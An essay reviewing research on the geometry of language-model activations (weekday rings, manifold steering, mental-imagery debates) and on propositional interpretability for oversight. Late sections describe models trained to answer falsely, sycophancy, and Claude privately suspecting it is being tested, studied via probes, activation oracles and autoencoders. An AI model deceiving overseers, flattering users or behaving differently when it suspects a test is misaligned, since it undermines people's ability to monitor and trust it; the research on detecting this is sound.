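The second assumption concerns distance. For two values a small distance *d* apart, the cosine similarity of their directions *u* and *v* depends only on *d*, and it falls as *d* grows:

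cos(u, v) = g(d²) ≈ 1 − c·d²

Here *c* is a positive constant. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v) ≈ 2c·d²

So a short step of size *d* in the concept corresponds to a step of size √(2c)·*d* along the curve. Because the factor √(2c) is the same everywhere, the length of any path along the curve is √(2c) times the length of the matching path in the concept. Someone who knows only the activations could therefore recover all the distances within the concept, up to a choice of unit.

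This works only for distances measured along the curve. On a ring of radius 1, two hues a quarter-turn apart are 1.57 apart along the ring and 1.41 apart in a straight line. Opposite hues are 3.14 apart along the ring and 2 apart in a straight line. Doubling the difference in hue therefore doubles the distance along the ring but increases the straight-line distance by less than half.

Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest routes through the links. Twentieth-century years in GPT-2 came out in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. On a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), the distances between years correlated with the route lengths at 0.99. The scale counts back from GPT-2's release, so the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, which makes sense if a model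 has more to distinguish in the recent past. But the researchers chose this scale after the obvious one had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks. For dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, the first scale they tried gave a correlation of 0.97. Colours fitted only weakly.

The theory also suggests why the curves bend so much. If later layers read activations through weighted sums, they can get little more than the value itself from a straight line. A curve that bends through more dimensions lets them read more functions of the value, such as its square or, for weekdays, whether the gym in the earlier example is open. Modell and colleagues point out that the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B also extend into a third dimension, which the flat plots of Engels and colleagues did not show.

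### An activation as a sum of points on curves

An activation usually carries many concepts at once. In 2026 Bhalla and colleagues proposed a general form for this, which they call the *additive mixture of manifolds*:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ

Each *m* is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the model's many manifolds contribute to any one activation. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday in 1987, the sum might include a point on a temperature curve, one on the weekday loop and one on a curve of years. If every manifold is a straight ray, this view reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

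Reading an activation then means finding which manifolds are present and where the activation lies on each. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that a tool should limit how many manifolds are present at a time, but not how many coordinates are nonzero within each one. Their *block-sparse featurizers* replace each atom with a small block of directions and limit only the number of active blocks. On artificial data built from known shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in a shape, while the comparable figure for an ordinary sparse autoencoder was 53%. In an outside test, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) also found that blocks did much better than single atoms, though some shapes were still split between two blocks.

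A block, however, is a flat subspace that contains the curve but doesn't specify its shape, and Olah's broader version of the linear view already allows features to occupy such subspaces. So the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Lee and colleagues list the weekday circle as a counterexample to the claim that all features are single directions, but Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, considers curved manifolds compatible with both the linear representation hypothesis and superposition. The camps still disagree about whether someone who knows the directions but not the shape has understood the feature.

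### Colours, temperatures, ages and years

Bhalla and colleagues looked for curves in Llama 3.1 8B by filling in templates such as "They are {age} years old" and plotting the activations at the last word. Temperatures and ages each lay along a line, often a bent one, and years lay along a helix. About 900 colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. When the researchers moved an activation in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, the probabilities of related words changed smoothly. The plots alone are weaker evidence, because activations from prompts that differ only in a number are bound to vary mostly with that number, and ordinary text is much less uniform.

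Modell's 2026 study used more varied material, the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Modell's method searches for any smooth function of the year that a weighted sum of activation values can recover, rather than fixing in advance what a probe should predict. In Llama 2 7B, several of these functions together traced a curve along which the decades were roughly separable. Moving activations along the curve changed the release year the model gave for a work.

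In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the curve matters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the activations for each answer at a late layer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves were strongly correlated, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. When they used straight-line distances between activations instead, the correlation fell to 0.53 for months and 0.36 for ages.

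Wurgaft and colleagues then moved activations from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the nearby days. On average, outputs along the curve stayed 2.8 times closer to those the model produces on its own. They conclude that steering means finding the right geometry rather than the right direction. But both routes end at the same activation, so following the curve helps only if someone wants the values in between, and not if they just want the model to say "Thursday".

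### What its holders conclude, and what they concede

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls geometric structures "the data structures of neural networks". It argues that you can't understand a model's computations without knowing the shapes they work on, just as you can't fully understand how a program sorts a list without knowing how it stores the list. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that interpretability should aim to recover and manipulate whole shapes.

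One of Goodfire's examples is a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An ordinary dictionary covers this curve with 23 atoms. Their automatic labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'", statistical correlation, and human evolutionary history, but none mentions rhyme. A safety team reading the labels one at a time would probably not guess that the model was tracking sounds. Goodfire still considers dictionaries useful for breaking activations down at scale. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a stopgap method for finding curves by grouping atoms according to when they are active.

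Proponents of this view acknowledge its assumptions. Bhalla and colleagues write that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use the word for curved structures that activations appear to lie on, and leave open whether real activations meet the mathematical definition. They also don't claim that networks satisfy the additive mixture, and Fel and colleagues call it a hypothesis.

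For the days of the week, researchers have activations for only seven values, and a fitting procedure produces the curve between them. According to Modell and colleagues' own theory, a concept with only seven values should give seven separate points. The theory gives a loop only if one assumes that the model represents something continuous, such as the passage of time through the week.

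## The view that a shape may not be the model's own

A third view is that shapes like the weekday loop may not show how the model represents time. The fitting procedure may produce the curve between the measured points, and the order of the points may come from the text the model learned from. Psychologists had a similar argument in the 1970s about whether people think in pictures, and it produced a general reason to doubt that anyone can work out the format of a representation from behaviour.

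### Rotating objects in the mind

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape and differed at most in orientation. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other. The subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could without making mistakes.

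For the "same" pairs, the response time rose linearly with the angle between the two objects. It was about 1 second when the orientations matched and 4 to 6 seconds, depending on the person, when they differed by 180 degrees. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the plane of the page, although they change the drawing much more. The subjects said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other. The slope of the line implies an imagined rotation speed of about 60 degrees per second.

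Shepard took this as evidence of an analog process that passes through the orientations in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* entry describes a rival explanation by Just and Carpenter, who tracked people's eyes and suggested that larger angles required more glances back and forth between the two pictures. But this doesn't explain an earlier experiment in which Cooper and Shepard showed people a single tilted letter. Response times still rose with the tilt, even though there was no second picture to glance at.

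Kosslyn, the best-known defender of picture-like images, built a computer simulation with Shwartz that represents an image as a set of points in a two-dimensional space and rotates it in small steps. Kosslyn and Pomerantz (1977), in *Imagery, propositions, and the form of internal representations*, argued that if people used a list of propositions instead, they should find it especially easy to mentally turn an object upside down, because they could just swap left with right and top with bottom. A 45-degree turn would need more complicated substitutions, yet people take longer to turn an object 180 degrees.

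Pylyshyn, the leading critic of this reading, later argued in *Mental imagery* (2002) that people who imagine a scene simulate what they believe they would see. They know, without having to think about it, that a real object must pass through the angles in between to turn upside down. If they imagine the turn that way, a bigger one will take longer, whatever format their brains use to represent it.

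Pylyshyn illustrates this *tacit knowledge* explanation with a sealed box that sends English words in Morse code. Its two short pulses for *i* usually come before the single short pulse for *e*, except after the pulses for *c*, because English spelling follows that rule. Nobody could find the reason for this pattern in the box's wiring, and the same box would produce a different pattern if it had different words to send.

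Tacit knowledge explains results most convincingly when the experimenter tells people to imagine something. Shepard and Metzler gave no such instruction, so their subjects had less reason to act out a rotation. Pylyshyn also admits that he doesn't really believe imagery works like all other reasoning. He claims only that nobody has explained precisely how it differs.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

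Anderson, a psychologist who had defended propositional theories, concluded that experiments like these couldn't settle the question for either side. *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) divides any theory of this kind into three processes. *E* turns a stimulus *S* into an internal representation, *T* transforms it, and *D* turns the result into a response, so the response is D(T(E(S))). An experimenter observes only the stimulus, the response and the time between them.

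Now take a second format, and suppose that a function *f* translates every representation in the first format into one in the second without losing any distinctions. Its inverse *f*⁻¹ translates back. A rival theory can then use these processes, each read from right to left:

E\* = f∘E,  T\* = f∘T∘f⁻¹,  D\* = D∘f⁻¹

When the three run in sequence, each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* before it, so the rival gives the same response to every stimulus:

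D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S)))

The rival also goes through matching steps in the same order. If each step takes as long as its counterpart, the reaction times match too.

Anderson works through the case of a tilted letter R. In the pictorial theory, the mind stores a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates it slightly at each step until it is upright, and compares it with a stored R. In the propositional theory, the mind stores a list of line segments with their lengths and their angles to an axis, and each step changes the angles slightly. Both theories imply that larger tilts take longer.

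This also answers Kosslyn and Pomerantz. A grid doesn't explain why the rotation has to be gradual, since a computer can turn a grid by 180 degrees as quickly as by 1. Either side can assume that the process takes small steps.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. Hayes-Roth objected to the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories, and denied that a propositional model deserves equal credence just because it can fit the data. Anderson had already conceded part of this, granting that the rival model may need to translate back and forth very fast to match the original's speed, and that simplicity or efficiency might count against it. So the theorem shows that behaviour can't prove which format is used, but behaviour can still make one format more plausible than another.

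### What access to the internals changes

Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological evidence. If researchers found a grid of data on the surface of the brain that matched a picture of an object, Anderson thought further doubt would be unreasonable. But nobody had found anything like that, and the available brain evidence required longer chains of inference than reaction times did.

People who study language models are in a much better position because they can read every activation and weight, change an activation, and run the model again. One network might rotate a grid, while another stores a list, translates it into a grid, rotates the grid and translates it back. The two might give the same answers at the same speed, so an experimenter who sees only behaviour could miss a mimic like Anderson's. An experimenter who can trace the operations would see that they differ. That difference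 matters to Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, who want to define formats in purely computational terms.

A smaller version of the problem remains, because researchers find only lists of numbers inside a model and have to supply the description themselves. Suppose the activations for the seven weekdays lie in order around a circle. Researchers could describe them as seven positions on a continuous ring or as seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle, and both descriptions fit the points. To choose between them, researchers have to check whether any text produces activations in the gaps between the points, and whether later layers treat those activations as values between two days.

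### Circles from word counts

Pylyshyn's box has a counterpart in language models too, since a pattern in a model's activations may come from a regularity in its training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that word counts alone can produce a circle. They study word embeddings, in which a simple program gives each word a list of numbers, using only how often pairs of words appear near each other. The score that matters for words *i* and *j* is approximately

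M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where *P_ij* is how often the two words appear together and *P_i* and *P_j* are how often each appears at all. The score is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. With enough numbers per word, the dot products of the embeddings reproduce these scores.

In Wikipedia, the score for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. A made-up example with four seasons shows why it leads to a circle. Suppose each season scores 2 with itself, 1 with either neighbour and 0 with the opposite season. Subtracting the average score, 1, leaves 1, 0 and −1. The following vectors have exactly those dot products:

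winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0), autumn (0, −1)

They lie on a circle in calendar order, although the program had only a table of scores to work from.

Karkada and colleagues prove the general result. With translation symmetry and evenly spaced values that wrap around, the coordinates are sine and cosine waves. Up to a rotation, month *j* has the coordinates

(a₁cos(2πj/12), a₁sin(2πj/12), a₂cos(4πj/12), a₂sin(4πj/12), …)

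The first pair circles once a year, the second pair twice, and so on. In real text, the way the score falls with distance makes *a*₂ smaller than *a*₁ and later amplitudes smaller still. A plot of the two main directions therefore shows a clean circle, while the remaining directions add bends. Years don't wrap around, so they give an open curve with ripples. The formulas also fit the activations of large language models well.

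The circle doesn't depend on months appearing near each other. The researchers removed every month-to-month score from their Wikipedia table of 25,000 words and computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers each. The months, excluding "May" because it has other meanings, still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" indicate the season, and a handful of strongly seasonal words is enough to recover the order.

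The proofs cover only word embeddings, whereas language models also adjust each word's activation to its context. For instance, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months' activations becomes more circular from layer to layer. Word counts may explain the initial arrangement, but they can't explain how the model adjusts it to context.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the month circle in a small network whose task doesn't require it to do anything with dates. The network is trained to compress a record of which of 10,000 words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia, and then reconstruct the record. When space is limited, it encodes related words so that they help to reconstruct each other, as "December" does for "Christmas". As a result, the months form a circle. When the researchers gave the network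 more space, the months moved towards separate perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared.

They contrast this with shapes that a network learns because its task requires them. They trained another small network to judge the relative positions of American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network had no correlations between cities to copy. It still learned coordinates, and linear probes could predict the map positions of cities left out of the fitting with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the directions for those coordinates and set the rest of each city's embedding to its average, the network's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give.

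A circle that comes from word counts may still be useful to the model, and Karkada and colleagues cite work in which models compute with such shapes. But if training on text tends to produce the circle whether or not the model uses it, finding the circle is little evidence of use. To meet the exploitation criterion, the model must perform some operation that depends on the arrangement, which a plot can't show.

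### Smooth changes at a late layer

In their manifold steering experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues went beyond plots by comparing distances between the model's outputs with distances between its activations, measured either along the fitted curve or in a straight line. The activations came from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The team repeated the comparison on two artificial tasks and on a model that predicts video frames.

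| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| 5 × 5 grid of words | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 9 × 9 cylinder of words | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Car position in video | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The weekday row is the least informative about the gaps. For seven evenly spaced points on a perfect circle, arc and straight-line distances already correlate at 0.99. All these distances are also between measured days, so they don't show whether a point between two days means anything.

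The steering results, in which probability shifted smoothly from one day to the next along the curve, bear more directly on that question. The researchers also worked backwards, starting from a smooth path through the outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve moderately well, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for a straight line.

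In the grid and cylinder tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues gave arbitrary words positions on an invented layout and prompted the model with a random walk between neighbouring words. They argue that training statistics can't explain the resulting shapes, because the words got their positions only from the prompt. They are right about training, but the prompt has its own co-occurrence statistics, since words that are neighbours on the layout repeatedly appear next to each other in the prompt.

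The video test used a small model trained on Mountain Car, a simulation of a car that has to build up speed to get out of a valley. The model turns each frame into 64 numbers and predicts the next frame. Steering along the fitted curve produced frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line produced a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped to its destination.

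The frames are better evidence than the correlation of 0.99. For the correlation, the researchers calculated the "behaviour" from how close an activation is to the average activation for each car position. Both distances compared therefore come from the same activations, so some agreement between them is built in.

### Seven states at an early layer

Layer 28 is close to the output, where a small change in the activation leads fairly directly to a small change in the probabilities. Smooth steering there may therefore reveal little about how the model represents days before it starts choosing an answer. Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve in the same model but steered 26 layers earlier, at layer 2.

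They changed the activation at the day's name in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They used these rather than questions about weekdays, which would have pushed the model towards naming a day and might have made its behaviour look more discrete than its representation. As they moved round the ring in equal steps, the output and the layer-28 activation barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, like a staircase with seven steps. The response was much smoother when they steered at layer 28 instead.

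Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how much the layer-28 activation changes when they slightly change the layer-2 activation. Earlier studies had found that the activations a model produces on ordinary text tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity. Around the weekday ring, sensitivity dipped at each of the seven days. These low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

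The size of the effect depends on the direction of the nudge. For nudges along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as it was at the days themselves, Mistral 7B 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. Over all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The spokes are therefore clear in Llama and Mistral 7B, but they are a modest feature of the surrounding space.

The staircase also appeared with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, so the choice of sentences doesn't explain it. But the early and late interventions in that comparison also differ in position. The early one is at the day named in the question, and the late one is where the model is about to answer. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from whether the model is reading a day or choosing one.

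### What lies between two weekdays

Even if later layers respond in steps, the gaps might still represent something. Gupta and colleagues first tested the most obvious candidate, the time of day. Olah had proposed a similar test of whether a model puts "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

They gave the model sentences that combined each weekday with 22 different clock times. Late hours shifted the activation towards the next day and early hours towards the previous one, as Engels and colleagues had reported. But the largest shift was only 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

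The researchers then tested whether the small shift affects the model's predictions, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along a separate "late minus early" direction made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the opposite push made it 1.8 hours earlier. This is the study's strongest result because it shows that the model does represent the time of day, but that the later layers read it from somewhere other than the angle on the ring. Using that angle to infer the model's time of day would therefore be a mistake.

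A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean that the model is unsure which day it is. The researchers tested this with 6,720 sentences, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," that varied in how strongly they favoured one day. If the ring encoded uncertainty, a sentence split evenly between two days should land about halfway along the arc between them. Instead, the activations stayed near one day's spoke and were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than those for sentences that named one day with certainty. That fits Olah's picture of rays, in which distance from zero represents how strongly something is present. The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close together for the two groups of activations to separate cleanly.

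The last test used 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, in case the gaps held something nobody had thought of. At first the activations seemed to fill the gaps, because those for a single day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart.

To find out why, Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating them around the ring. However, every excerpt ended in a day's name, so the test could miss intermediate values that appear only when a text describes a time without naming the day.

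Gupta and colleagues claim only that they could find no meaning in the arcs between the days, not that the circle is an illusion. They concede that the curve they fitted may partly explain the high sensitivity on the arcs, and that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations. The output scores for the day names also account for much of the seven-step pattern, which weakened but did not disappear when the team excluded those scores.

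The most important limit is the choice of concept. Weekdays are about as likely as any concept to look discrete, because English has seven names for days and none for a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. The researchers leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. Mountain Car is a harder case for the sceptics, because the car passes through the positions between any two points on its track, and steering along the curve produced recognisable frames of the car at those positions.

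## The view that safety needs sentences

Someone who wants to know whether a model is planning harm may not care what a point between Monday and Tuesday represents on a ring of weekdays. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that overseeing an AI system requires knowing its *propositional attitudes*, which are stances towards whole propositions, such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true, or giving it a probability of 25%.

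### From concepts to attitudes

Suppose a feature dictionary shows that the atoms for "kill" and "humans" are active. Both would be active whether the model was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An atom for "not" would help only if researchers could tell what it applied to.

We also need to know whether a system believes a proposition or wants it to be true. A system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has the war as its goal. Chalmers therefore distinguishes *conceptual interpretability*, which identifies the concepts a system uses, from *propositional interpretability*, which identifies what it believes, wants or supposes.

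None of this requires sentences inside the model. Chalmers thinks a neural network can have attitudes even if its design isn't built around them, and he defines attitudes loosely enough that a thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees. His claim is about content and the system's attitude to it. It leaves open how the system represents that content, so someone who thinks models compute with rings and maps can accept it.

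### Thought logging

Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which a second system would record an AI system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only the currently active attitudes, the most significant ones, or those that match a query. A fuller log would add the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

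Existing tools fall well short of this. Probes can test for whole propositions, such as whether a key is in a chest. But each proposition needs its own probe and labelled examples, so probes can't reveal a thought that nobody anticipated. Probes also detect something like belief, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to train a probe to detect a model's goals without independent information about those goals.

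Feature dictionaries are more open-ended. They give a running list of active features, which resembles a crude log. However, most of these features represent concepts, and no dictionary could have a feature for every proposition. Some features may not represent concepts at all. For example, a feature that is active when a model flatters its user may mark a habit, which the model could have without a concept of flattery. Many models write out their reasoning in sentences before answering, but this reasoning often misstates why the model gave its answer and probably leaves a lot out.

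### Maps and pictures in the log

A mouse's map of its surroundings doesn't divide into parts the way a sentence does, but Chalmers still wants the log to include such maps. The map represents the world as being a certain way and can be true or false, so Chalmers counts it as a *generalized propositional attitude*. One can specify its content as a spatial structure or as a set of possible worlds (all the ways the world could be that fit the map).

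The map of the four towns and the three sentences fit exactly the same possible worlds, so a log of possible worlds would have the same entry for a model that stores the map and a model that stores the sentences. This answers the worry that a spatial format would keep content out of the log. But the models differ in what each can read off quickly, and the entry omits that difference. That information would have to be recorded with the mechanisms.

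Possible worlds also handle small errors badly. If the map puts Cedar two kilometres too far north, the real world isn't in the set, so the map is as false as one that puts Cedar on another continent. A spatial structure makes the error measurable.

Someone also has to write the entry in a form people can read. Stating the distance between every pair of 100 towns would take 4,950 sentences. A list of coordinates is much shorter, but it is harder to understand than a map.

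Chalmers anticipates part of this problem. Some propositions may have no expression in human language, and a log would need new notation for them. Perception may also have contents that go beyond language. To log those, Chalmers suggests special tools, such as one that gives the reader an experience of redness. A less rich substitute would be a mathematical specification of redness.

These concessions keep the view consistent, but translating a model's content still requires solving the format problem. Before researchers can describe the content mathematically, they have to find out which quantities the model represents and how its activations encode them. That was the hard part of the work on line lengths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers first probed for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

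Sentences do have a clear advantage for the cases Chalmers starts from. A map has no mark for "don't" or "if", and its layout doesn't show whether it represents a belief or a goal, since the same drawing can be a survey of an existing street or a plan for a new one.

### Binding a name to an attribute

The most direct attempt to read propositions from activations is Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). They gave a 13-billion-parameter model short texts about two people, each with a name, a country, a job and a favourite food. For example, from "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru," their method should recover LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

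Ordinary linear probes find the names and countries. The difficulty is working out which goes with which. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had found that an activation contains one vector for the word's meaning and another, the *binding vector*, that marks what it belongs with:

Alice: f(Alice) + b₀  Laos: g(Laos) + c₀

Bob: f(Bob) + b₁  Peru: g(Peru) + c₁

The new method looks for a small subspace in which b₀ is similar to c₀ but not to c₁. The researchers first moved the binding vectors of the two people to their midpoint, and did the same for the two countries. This reduced the model's accuracy on who lived where to chance, or one half. Next they shifted the name activations by a vector *x* and the country activations by a vector *y*, in opposite directions for the two people, and measured the average probability *F*(*x*, *y*) of a correct answer. If *x* and *y* match, the pairs become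 distinguishable again and *F* rises. The second derivative of *F*, taken once in *x* and once in *y*, shows which directions match. About 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough.

The method builds a proposition by pairing each country, job or food with the name whose activation is most similar to its own in this subspace. This similarity is a relation between carriers, and the model uses it. When the researchers swapped two names' activations within the subspace, the model swapped their countries too. So the method recovers propositions from a geometric relation that nearly meets the exploitation criterion.

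The table compares the probes with asking the model directly, both normally and after the instruction "Always answer the opposite." Each score is the number of propositions that are both correct and reported, divided by the number that are correct or reported.

| Text | Asking | Probes | Asking, "opposite" | Probes, "opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple template | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
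| Short story | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Story in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The probes are most useful when the model's answers are unreliable. After Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, asking the model scored 0.00, while the probes scored 0.68. On a stricter measure that required all six propositions to be right, the probes succeeded on only 55% of the ordinary stories and 26% of the Spanish ones.

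The method can't yet distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". It infers the predicate from the type of attribute, so a country can only produce a LivesIn proposition, and the method can't express that Alice has never lived in Laos. With three people, the similarity scores also didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

A layout of towns would be harder still. "Birch lies 30 km east of Alder" relates two things of the same type, in an order that matters, and includes a number, whereas these probes choose from fixed lists of 14 to 60 values. Feng and colleagues name two extensions that would help: changes of state and *role-filler binding*, in which a value attaches to a slot, such as a square on a board. Changes of state may be difficult to handle. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probes for reading which objects are in which boxes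 after a series of moves. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activation at the final token did not encode the contents of all the boxes, so a log might have to combine information from several places in the text.

### Tools that answer questions about activations

A newer approach is to train a language model to describe activations in ordinary English. In LatentQA, a method from Pan and colleagues, researchers use a prompt to give a model a known property, such as talking like a pirate. They save the model's activations from the conversation and have another language model write a question and answer about the property. They then fine-tune a separate model to answer the question from the activations, as Barez and colleagues explain. It is uncertain how well this skill carries over to properties outside the training data.

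Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training. Their *activation oracles* learn from about a million examples, which include LatentQA's questions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and the task of predicting up to 20 words or word pieces before or after the point where an activation comes from. To show the oracle an activation *v*, the researchers add it to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder in the question:

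h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on information that was absent from the text. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle saw only activations from a sentence giving a person's name. Its answers to questions such as what food the person liked were correct about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. They warn that oracles often guess, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty.

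In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) wrote new training questions meant to be answerable from the activations but hard to answer from the text alone. On a broader set of tests they also built, their improved oracle scored 0.435, up from 0.244 for the original, where zero is chance. It still often gave made-up answers. One remedy is to ask ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight samples agree. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases still had an answer.

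They also found that an oracle's scores can contain a graded signal that its words don't show. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No" regardless of the case. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic cases from the others fairly well, at 0.83 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

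### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

Oracles need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of the model together. The *verbalizer* turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* turns the paragraphs back into an activation *ĥ*. Both learn to make ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small. The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting from that style, since otherwise it could develop a private code. They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

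FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation and E means the average over many texts. A reconstructor that always returned *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But the descriptions also contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely more on recurring themes than on single claims.

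Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. For example, suppose the description of a point on the weekday ring is just "Tuesday". The reconstructor is a copy of the model, so it may already encode where Tuesday lies on the ring. It could then reproduce the point exactly even though the text never mentions a ring, an order or neighbouring days.

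The objection also applies to attitudes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect when Claude suspects it is in a test but doesn't say so. Their measure rose and fell as expected when they steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference, but point out that the state might represent how artificial the prompt looks rather than a belief about being in a test, a distinction that is essential for Chalmers's purposes.

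### Quantities, positions and layouts

None of the evaluations described here tests whether these tools can report a position, a distance or a layout. The closest tests involve ages, dates and arithmetic. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations reveal a blogger's age or when a book was written. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the original text. However, the answers were coarse, with only three age groups and three periods between 1700 and 1920. Scores for a book's period rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the date may drop out of the descriptions because it contributes too little to reconstruction.

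Results on arithmetic are less encouraging. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested NLAs for open models on maths problems that the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. It concluded that the descriptions reveal that reasoning "possibly, but definitely not reliably". For the smallest model, the reconstructions differed between problems but hardly changed when only the key number in a problem was changed.

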